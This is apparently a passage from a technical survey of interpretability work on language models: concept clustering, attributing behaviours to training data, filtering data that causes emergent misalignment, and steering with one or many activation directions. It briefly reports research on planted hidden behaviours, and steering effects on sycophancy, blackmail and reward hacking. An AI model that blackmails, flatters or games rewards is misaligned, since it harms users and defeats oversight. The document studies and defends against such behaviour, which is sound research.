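In Gemma, the mixtures' median score was roughly double that of SAE directions and of the difference in means. In Llama it was about a third higher, with weaker results at layer 8. Using more clusters did not consistently help. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any of these methods, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. The mixtures' advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, though the text was somewhat less fluent.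 At Gemma's later layer, fluency was 0.85 to 0.90 for the mixtures and 1.00 for SAEs.

The methods also steered towards different concepts. The mixtures used themes that described their own clusters, SAEs used the published descriptions of their directions, and ReFT-r1 used a separate list of 500 concepts. Some of the differences in score may therefore reflect how easy the concepts were to express.

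A smaller test at Gemma's later layer supports treating centroids as points to move towards rather than directions to add. Moving towards a centroid gave an average score of 0.24, while adding it gave 0.12. SAE directions worked slightly better when added (0.195) than when moved towards (0.177). All four scores are low on a scale that runs to 2, and the mixture's lead over SAEs is much smaller here than the doubled median suggests.

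Appapogu and colleagues tested the method independently in *MAxBench*. They trained mixtures with 9,000 clusters on general text, then used labelled examples to pick the cluster most specific to each concept. In Gemma-3-1B, sampling points from that cluster scored 1.40, better than SAEs (0.99) but worse than the affine subspaces (1.54 to 1.59). Random points around the labelled average scored 1.39, so much of the mixture's success in this model may come from the centroid alone.

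Clusters learned from general text can cover values that the labelled examples lack. For countries, the chosen cluster produced 65 mentions of countries missing from the labelled examples, compared with 26 to 36 for the affine subspaces. Results for weekdays were less consistent, with the mixture scoring between 1.34 and 1.55 in three models but only 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because Llama's weekdays are spread over several clusters, so picking a single cluster would miss most of them.

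## Linking training examples and sampled texts to concepts

Researchers who have found a direction for a concept such as sycophancy may want to know which training texts led the model to learn it. This matters most for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general language model into an assistant, because developers can remove or rewrite the texts responsible. Researchers may also want to ask a model the same question hundreds of times and find out which of its answers come from the same internal process.

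### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training text's effect on a model is to remove the text, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every text would take far too much computation, so influence functions estimate the effect from a model trained only once. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

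Suppose training minimises the average loss over all texts, and we give one text, z, a little extra weight in that average. The network's weights then shift at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which records how that loss changes with each of the network's weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it captures how strongly the training data as a whole resists each change to the weights. Let φ be any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the loss on a test text. The influence of z on φ is

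I(z) = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The best θ is their mean, 3. At that point the gradient for 6 is −3 and H is 1, so extra weight on 6 raises θ at a rate of 3. Removing 6 is equivalent to changing its weight by −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The formula gives the right direction but underestimates the fall because it is accurate only for tiny changes in weight.

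A language model's Hessian is far too large to compute, so most researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC. The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a unique best solution, which neural networks generally don't have.

### Influence on a concept

Influence functions often pick out training texts that share words with the test text but not its meaning. To address this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on the test text with v·a, the dot product of a concept direction v and the test text's activation a. The influence score then estimates how much v·a would rise if a training text were given more weight. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes a similar change to find training texts that influenced a single neuron, attention head or SAE feature.

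For v, Kowal and colleagues mainly used persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on answers that show a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and on answers that don't. Concept Influence still needs test texts on which to measure the concept, so Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly.

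The full score takes a lot of computation, but a series of simplifications leads to two scores that need much less. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the network's weights. Concept Influence is then −(J_testᵀv)ᵀH⁻¹(J_trainᵀg).

1. Replace H with the identity matrix. This discards what the rest of the training data says about which weights can easily change. The score becomes −vᵀMg, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ describes how learning from the training text carries over to the test text.
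2. Replace M with the identity matrix as well. The score becomes −v·g, and the test text drops out. The score now treats a lesson learned from one text as if it changed the activations of all texts in the same way.
3. Replace −g with a_train − a_own, where a_train is the activation for the answer in the training data and a_own is the activation for the answer that the model currently gives to the same prompt. This gives v·(a_train − a_own), the "projection difference" that Chen and colleagues had already used.
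4. Leave out a_own. The remaining score, v·a_train, is a plain dot product, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

They describe the cheaper scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the third step is closer to an analogy. The vector −g is the change in activation that would most quickly make the training answer more likely, and nothing guarantees that the difference between two answers' activations points the same way. (Their formulas also omit the minus sign, without which the third step would reverse the ranking.)

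The fourth step matters when the model already shows the trait. Suppose a training answer has a reading of 7.6 and the model's own answer to the same prompt has a reading of 7.4. For a second prompt, the two readings are 2.6 and 0.6. The vector filter ranks the first training example higher, though it would teach the model almost nothing new. Projection difference gives the examples scores of 0.2 and 2.0, so it ranks the second higher.

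| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---:|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures exclude the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model must generate its own answer to every prompt.

### Filtering and retraining

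To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The bad examples in their four datasets were extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The other half of each dataset was benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. Another language model then scored how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

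Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the evil score in every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions each time. The scores that take less compute were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the training texts resemble the questions that reveal the trait. On the mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The original model does not necessarily represent an arithmetic error as evil, even if training on the error makes the model more evil. Projection difference did best for sycophancy on two of the datasets, perhaps because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic and the score accounts for that.

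Conversely, training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of the insecure code dataset produced an evil score of about 10, compared with about 1 for the full dataset. So a small part of the data can have a large effect, but some of the increase may come from leaving out the benign half.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Evil scores generally rose with the amount of data, so the lower score may be partly due to the smaller training set.

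Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends the approach to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, became more willing to comply with some harmful requests during this stage. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations for answers given after the stage and those given before it. They then ranked 378,000 training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the two answers in each pair matched the direction of that average.

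Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a gradient-based method or by another language model. Swapping which answer was marked as better in those pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, versus $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model. But both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

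### Groups of training texts

A list of influential texts doesn't show what they have in common, so Kowal and colleagues ran the training texts through an SAE and grouped them by which of its directions were active. They then added up each group's influence on an answer in which the fine-tuned model encouraged violent revenge.

With ordinary influence functions, the top groups were about legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence, they were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and consisted almost entirely of bad examples. Removing whole groups also changed the evil score more when they were chosen with Concept Influence. The paper notes that the top group from Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group from influence functions, but these scores aren't comparable, because Concept Influence measures a change in an activation and influence functions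 measure a change in a loss.

*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Suppose such a model produces a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu, and the character's owner wants to know which training images contributed. TRAK, an efficient version of influence functions, mostly retrieves other pencil drawings.

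*Concept-TRAK* separates the character from the style by changing φ. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image. The method uses the difference between the predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing" as the concept direction. Each training image's score estimates how much learning from it pushes the predictions in this direction. The score can cover a concept in general or as it appears in one picture. For a generated bulldog, the second version retrieves images of similar dogs. The paper reports large improvements over earlier methods at retrieving the right images. This is useful for tracing sources, but it is a weaker test than retraining without those images.

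### When removing the texts does little

Influence scores can fail even when we know which texts a model learned a fact from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that only the documents they added could have been the source. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC fell less sharply, from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout.

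One cause is the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a token that the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth as much as it would without the factor, even if that token states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then weakens the signal further. With 50 documents for each fact and distractors that imitated the wording of the test question, one simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Removing the factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 100%.

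A behaviour may also not come from any small set of texts. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, activation differences, EK-FAC and another language model, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it any less. Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced.

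The same methods mostly worked in a test where the researchers had planted the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 benign examples, and had each method choose 6,000 to remove.

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
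| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Filtering by activation differences removed fewer of the financial examples than EK-FAC did, but it halved the rate of misaligned answers. This suggests that some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others, so counting how many a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining the model and measuring the effect.

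Rosser and Lee suspect that filtering failed elsewhere because OLMo already had many of the behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. Training it on coding problems alone produced all seven behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Persona vectors from early in OLMo 3's pretraining still steered the finished assistant, so the directions existed long before fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of OLMo that had seen less assistant-like text. They trained only a small add-on to the model with 1% of the usual data, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

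### Rewriting instead of removing

Influential examples may still be useful places to intervene. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Keeping the prompts but rewriting the answers to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

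They then chose examples by their projection onto a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these to give an answer worked about as well as rewriting examples chosen by influence, but rewriting them to decline had little effect. Many of them probably declined already, since a high projection identifies texts that show a concept but is a poor measure of how much the model can still learn from them. The success of rewriting doesn't confirm the influence scores, because those scores predict the effect of changing the weight of an example's original answer, and that prediction failed.

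Training examples can also shape a direction without being necessary for it. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) trained probes for sex and age on a network that recognises individual gorillas from photographs. A linear probe's direction is a weighted sum of its training activations, so the researchers could calculate how much each photograph contributed to it. Maturing males, whose sex is harder to judge by eye, contributed more than their share. Yet removing all the photographs of any one gorilla and refitting the probe hardly changed its accuracy, because the other gorillas provided the same information. These results concern only the data used to fit the probe, since the researchers did not retrain the network.

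### Traits that nobody has named

Ranking texts by a concept direction requires choosing the concept first. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight persona directions, only the one for sycophancy distinguished the two sets on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. According to the paper, this difference may not be a clean sign of misalignment, and the method can't flag a problem outside the eight chosen traits.

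Researchers have tried to remove this limitation in two experiments. Goodfire measured how the model's answers to ordinary prompts changed after training, compared these changes with the difference between the two answers in each training pair, and clustered the similarities. One cluster reflected formatting changes, another reflected longer greetings, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. In one of those two, the training pairs favoured refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. A strongly positive or negative similarity therefore shows that a text and a change in behaviour involve the same concept, but not that the text caused the change.

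Kowal and colleagues used planted training examples to give a very small story-writing language model a hidden behaviour. They then used crosscoders, a variant of SAEs, to find directions that were new after this training, without using any knowledge of the behaviour. Ranking training examples by their influence on these directions separated the planted examples from the ordinary ones with an average precision of about 0.95, where random ranking would give 0.5. The method has not yet been tested on a large model or on a behaviour that arose by accident.

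### Clustering a model's answers

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) clusters whole answers to the same question, whereas the mixtures in the previous section cluster single activations. The paper samples 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions, with at most 20 tokens per answer.

They described each answer by two vectors. The first represents its meaning and comes from a separate model that turns text into vectors. The second represents its mechanism and comes from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a multilayer perceptron's output from its input. For each feature that was active on the question, the researchers multiplied its strength by the gradient of the answer tokens' scores with respect to that strength, and averaged over the answer. Before rescaling, an entry of 2 means that removing the feature would,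 to first order, lower the average token score by 2.

Answers with similar meanings sometimes had very different mechanism vectors, and answers with different meanings sometimes had similar ones. K-means clusters that were compact in one description could be scattered in the other. Cho and colleagues therefore chose clusters by minimising

H(C) + β[γD_meaning + (1 − γ)D_mechanism]

H(C) is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is 0 for a single cluster and grows as the answers spread over more of them. D_meaning is the average squared distance from each answer's meaning vector to its cluster's mean. D_mechanism is the average distance from each answer's mechanism vector to its cluster's median, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. More probable answers count for more. γ balances meaning against mechanism, and β sets how much extra entropy to accept for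 more detail. The combined quantity is called a rate-distortion objective, after the theory of how much information a compressed message loses.

The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits it when the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in entropy. For example, dividing a single cluster into two equal halves raises the entropy H by log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1, the algorithm makes this split only if it lowers the weighted average of the two distances by more than 0.69. It also removes clusters when the accuracy they add no longer outweighs the entropy they add.

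For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", β = 0.5 gave three clusters. One contained answers that named solo singers and put the song title in bold, another contained answers that named bands and described their members, and the third contained plainly formatted answers. Each cluster included many different wrong names, so the main differences in mechanism concerned the style of the answer rather than the choice of singer. Raising β to 1 gave nine clusters, which separated, for example, bands introduced by genre from bands introduced by a list of members.

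Cho and colleagues report that their clusters had a lower combined distance than k-means clusters in 94% of comparisons with similar entropy. Much of this advantage probably comes from how each method places its centres. At one setting, their method put nearly all the answers to each question in one cluster, with a mechanism distance of 18.85. K-means on the mechanism vectors used more clusters but had a distance of 45.08. Splitting a cluster can't increase the distance to the nearest median, so the grouping can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is that k-means uses means instead of medians as centres.

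### Steering the clusters

The steering test is a better check of whether the clusters reflect real mechanisms. For each cluster, the researchers chose the most typical answer and took the five or ten features with the largest entries in its mechanism vector. They weakened or strengthened these features while the model read the question, and measured how the scores of other answers in the cluster changed. If the answers share a mechanism, features from one should affect the rest.

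On the ambiguous questions, the correlation between edit strength and the change in scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.39, depending on the settings. With features from a randomly chosen answer in the same cluster, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. With clusters based only on meaning, it was close to zero, so similar meaning was a poor guide to which features would work.

These effects are modest, and they were less convincing on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the correlations were between 0.24 and 0.42, but a randomly chosen answer did as well as the most typical one. In Qwen3-8B, all the correlations were close to zero. The measure also compares an answer's tokens with the average over the model's whole vocabulary, not with answers in other clusters. A feature that made every sensible answer more likely would therefore pass the test, even if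 it didn't distinguish one cluster from another.

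## Steering with several directions or clusters

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text is about. If activations fall into clusters, one vector may suit some clusters but not others. Several methods from 2026 therefore let the edit depend on the activation. In later tests, one of these methods, with its standard settings, behaved almost exactly like the single vector it replaces.

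### What one vector can do

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues computed vectors for hundreds of concepts. The vectors transferred well between human languages, and the researchers could combine them to steer a model towards several concepts at once. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Classifiers built on the same vectors detected hallucinations and toxic text more accurately than models that judged the finished output.

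Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, averaged the activations for those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then found the principal components that explained half the variance in activations on emotionally neutral texts, and projected these components out of the emotion vectors.

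To test whether the vectors affect the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector at the tokens that named them. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion's reading had predicted the unsteered preferences. Steering may partly change what the model takes the activity to be, but the vectors clearly affect its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the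 task as intended).

A fixed vector also needs a fixed strength, which can be too weak for one text and too strong for another. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) keep the direction d but calculate the strength from the current activation x. They add (c·x + b)d to x, and learn the vector c and the number b separately for each layer from ten example prompts and answers. Removing a unit direction d by projection is the special case where c = −d and b = 0.

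This method, CLAS, had higher average accuracy across 11 tasks, such as translation and step-by-step reasoning, than fixed-strength steering in all 12 combinations of four models and three ways of computing d. With one sentiment vector, it could make one field of a structured answer positive and another negative. Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from using a different strength at each layer, since the fixed-strength version used the same strength everywhere. CLAS could also steer with a random direction on several tasks, though usually less well. So when the strength is learned from examples of the desired output, successful steering is weak evidence that d represents the concept.

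### What a single vector assumes

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind the difference in means using optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. If both groups of activations are Gaussians with the same covariance, so they differ only by a shift, the best map adds the difference in means to every point.

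Suppose instead that the activations are single numbers. Those without the concept have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those with it have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The best map is then 5 + 2x, which shifts 1 by 6, to 7, and −1 by 4, to 3. Adding 5 to every activation would produce the right mean but half the right standard deviation.

Clusters can violate the assumption more severely. Suppose the source activations, which lack the concept, form two equal clusters centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the target activations form two equal clusters centred on (0, 2) and (10, −2). Both groups have a mean of (5, 0), so the difference in means is zero and steering with it does nothing. Steering each cluster separately would work, because adding 2 to the second coordinate moves the left source centre to the left target centre, and subtracting 2 does the same on the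 right.

### Three uses of a subspace

A steering method that uses a subspace may still move activations in only one direction. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, distinguishes three roles for the subspace.

Projection can clean a fixed steering vector, as when Sofroniew and colleagues projected the components of neutral text out of their emotion vectors. But the result is still a single vector. If the steering vector is (3, 4, 12) and we keep only its part in the plane of the first two entries, we get (3, 4, 0), and every activation still moves along this one direction. This is true even if the strength changes for each activation, as it does in CLAS.

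A subspace can also select which part of an activation to change. If we halve the first two entries of every activation, (2, 6, 1) changes by (−1, −3, 0) and (4, −2, 1) changes by (−2, 1, 0). These changes point in different directions, so the edit is multidimensional. Distributed alignment search uses a subspace this way when it swaps part of an activation between inputs. SEA (Spectral Editing of Activations, 2024) does so by multiplying the activation by matrices estimated from examples.

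A subspace can also limit what an edit changes, for example by keeping the steering vector perpendicular to another concept's direction. The SKOP method limits edits along directions that are especially likely to change which tokens the model attends to. These limits apply only at the edited layer, so Huang recommends testing the model's other abilities after the remaining layers have run.

### Conceptors

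A conceptor is a soft projection that keeps a fraction of each direction, rather than all or none of it. Herbert Jaeger developed conceptors for recurrent neural networks, and Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied them to language model activations in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*.

The conceptor C is the matrix that minimises the average of ‖x − Cx‖² over the example activations, plus α⁻² times the sum of its own squared entries. The first term rewards C for reproducing the activations, and the second keeps it small. The solution is

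C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where R is the average of xxᵀ. R resembles a covariance matrix, except that nobody has subtracted the mean. Along each principal direction of R, the conceptor keeps a share σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the average squared size of the activations along that direction.

For example, suppose the aperture α is 1 and the activations have average squared sizes of 9, 1 and 0.01 along three axes. The conceptor then multiplies an activation's components along those axes by 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01, which turns (3, 1, 0.1) into about (2.7, 0.5, 0.001). Raising α to 10 changes the multipliers to about 0.999, 0.99 and 0.5, so the conceptor keeps nearly everything that the examples contain.

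For each concept, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed one conceptor from the 200 activations of 100 sentence pairs with opposite values, such as positive and negative sentiment. At an aperture of 10, the shares in Gemma-2-2B add up to between 196 and 198, depending on the concept, out of a maximum of 200, one for each sentence. The conceptor at this setting is therefore practically an ordinary projection onto everything the sentences contain, including their topics and grammar. They also tried other apertures in the steering experiments.

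The conceptor pools both values, so it doesn't favour either one. On multiple-choice political questions, steering raised the average probability Gemma gave to left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80. The edit strengthened the model's existing leaning and made neutral answers less likely.

### Conceptors against vectors

Conceptor steering either replaces the activation z with βCz, where β sets the strength, or blends the two as (1 − β)z + βCz. Each method's win ratio is the share of prompts for which the steered answer scored higher on the target concept than the unsteered one. In Gemma-2-2B, conceptors reached win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 in most layers, while two methods that add a vector stayed around 0.50 to 0.62. But these results use the best settings for each layer, selected on the same 50 prompts used to calculate the win ratios.

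On 500 new prompts, the differences were smaller. For sentiment, conceptors scored 0.68 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.72 in Gemma-2-9B, while the better of the added vectors scored 0.56 and 0.61. For political leaning, conceptors scored 0.53 and 0.60, and the better added vector scored 0.50 and 0.51. For depressive language, conceptors scored 0.54 and 0.57, and the better added vector scored 0.50 and 0.55.

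One of the added vectors was the average of all 200 activations. The other, which the paper calls "DiffMean", was that average minus the average for random sentences. Neither was the ordinary difference in means. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose them so that, like the conceptor, they would not favour one value. A user who wants positive reviews would use the ordinary difference, and this experiment doesn't show that a conceptor would do better than that.

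The advantage in stability also depends on the edit. A setting counted as degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal, usually because the text had become repetitive. This happened in 58% of settings for the plain average, 30% for the average minus random sentences, and 13% for blending with a conceptor. Replacing the activation, which had the higher median win ratio, produced degenerate text in 38% of settings.

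### Combining conceptors with AND, OR and NOT

Conceptors can be combined without the examples they were computed from. NOT C is I − C, which keeps what C discards. A AND B is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, and A OR B is NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). If A and B have a principal direction in common and keep fractions a and b of it, A AND B keeps the fraction ab/(a + b − ab).

| A keeps | B keeps | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
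|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When two conceptors have equal apertures, OR gives the conceptor computed from the sum of their R matrices, much as if we had pooled the examples. The last row shows how far these rules are from ordinary logic, since a conceptor that keeps half of a direction still keeps a third of it under "A AND NOT A".

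Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and AND NOT on Gemma-2-2B using two pairs of concepts, with 300 multiple-choice questions per pair. In each question, one option matched both concepts, two matched only one concept each, and the fourth was neutral. They expected AND to work only for concepts with similar subspaces. They measured similarity by the average squared cosine between the subspaces' principal directions, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Political leaning and sentiment scored about 0.19, and attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights scored about 0.50.

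The clearest success was "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights". It raised the probability of the option about only abortion from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of the option about only LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22. The abortion conceptor alone raised the probability of the abortion option to only 0.25.

AND raised the probability of the option that matched both concepts from 0.29 to 0.34 for the similar pair and from 0.26 to 0.32 for the dissimilar pair, though the model didn't choose that option more often for the dissimilar pair. Two pairs with such close results are too few to establish that AND depends on similarity. The paper also reports only the best setting for each method, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are.

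### Matching clusters with optimal transport

CHaRS, the method of Abdullaev and colleagues, replaces the single shift with a blend of shifts between clusters. It has four steps.

1. Sort the source activations into K clusters with k-means, and do the same for the target activations.
2. Calculate the squared distance from every source centroid to every target centroid. Then find a plan for how much of each source cluster to send to each target cluster, so that the total squared distance is small and every target cluster receives its proper share. A regularisation term favours plans that spread each cluster over several targets.
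3. For each source cluster, calculate the shift from its centroid to the average of the centroids it is sent to, weighted by the plan.
4. While the model runs, give each source cluster a weight that falls with its distance from the current activation, and add the weighted average of the shifts, multiplied by the chosen strength.

In the example with two source and two target clusters, the squared distance from (0, 0) is 4 to (0, 2) and 104 to (10, −2). The best plan therefore pairs clusters on the same side, which gives shifts of (0, 2) and (0, −2). An activation at (0, 0) moves up by almost 2 if nearby clusters get nearly all the weight. If a broader weighting gives the two shifts weights of 0.77 and 0.23 at (2, 0), an activation there moves up by 0.77 × 2 − 0.23 × 2 ≈ 1.1. An activation at (5, 0), halfway between the source clusters, does not move because the two shifts cancel.

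The direction an activation moves now depends on where it starts, so the edit can be multidimensional. The method still assumes that matched clusters differ only by a shift. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving clusters different spreads, but this didn't help, possibly because they had too few examples to estimate the spreads.

### Toxicity and image style

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, a method that shifts and rescales each entry of the activation separately. They steered three models at every layer while the models continued 1,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic, followed by accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

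| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, Linear-AcT | MMLU, CHaRS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT in all three models, both on the main measure and when a language model was used as the judge. Abdullaev and colleagues write that CHaRS didn't harm general ability compared with Linear-AcT, but its MMLU accuracy was slightly lower in every model, and it was slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The toxicity experiment doesn't compare CHaRS with the difference in means, which is the comparison that matters most for the argument about clusters.

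They also applied CHaRS to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. The source activations came from 512 ordinary captions, and the target activations came from the same captions with a style added, such as "cyberpunk". CHaRS produced the cyberpunk style at lower strengths than Linear-AcT, and the images stayed closer to the original caption. However, in one image of a man with horses, CHaRS replaced the horses with cars.

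Forty-four people compared images from the two methods. For the sketch style, they picked CHaRS 79% of the time for style and 63% for content. For cyberpunk, they picked it 54% of the time for style and 60% for content. The 54% result is hard to tell from an even split because its reported standard deviation is 3.4 points.

### When several vectors act as one

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) made the missing comparison between steering with one vector and steering with several for toxicity, and proved a result that explains why the two might perform equally well. If we weight each source cluster's shift by the share of source activations in that cluster, the average shift always equals the difference in means, whichever plan matches the clusters.

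A valid plan moves all the weight from every source cluster and gives every target cluster its full weight. The weighted average of the starting points is therefore the source mean, and that of the destinations is the target mean, so the average shift is always the difference between the two means. In the two-cluster example, the sensible matching gives shifts of (0, 2) and (0, −2), while crossing the pairs gives (10, −2) and (−10, 2). Spreading each source cluster evenly over both targets gives average shifts of (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The overall average is zero in all three cases.

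CHaRS can therefore differ from ordinary steering only when an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes, and they barely differ with the settings in the released code. The code clusters the average activations of whole texts. The four centroids lie close together and far from any single token's activation, so each token's activation is about equally distant from all four, and the blended shift stays within a few percent of the difference in means.

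Makarov tested these settings on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, using 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. When Makarov steered one layer at twice the difference in means, CHaRS and the single vector produced identical text for about half the prompts. When Makarov steered every layer, the two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and fluency. Both models were small, however, and Makarov didn't test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, on which Abdullaev and colleagues had reported their largest improvements.

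Makarov then built a version that could behave differently by clustering the activations of individual tokens, matching each cluster to only a few others, and giving nearly all the weight to the clusters closest to the current token. The table shows how much toxicity each method left compared with the difference in means, at a strength of 3.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---:|---:|
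| CHaRS, released settings | +2% | +1% |
| Token clusters, 4 | −31% | −18% |
| Token clusters, 32 | −39% | −61% |
| Nearly constant vector from 32 token clusters | −30% | −29% |

Steering with 32 token clusters left much less toxicity than steering with a single vector. At equal strength, the text was somewhat less fluent than with the single vector, but a single vector strong enough to reach the same toxicity made it even less fluent. The two methods didn't differ significantly at a strength of 1, so the benefit appears only with strong steering. On harmless prompts, however, a strength of 3 raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to another language model, by 23% to 37% for every method.

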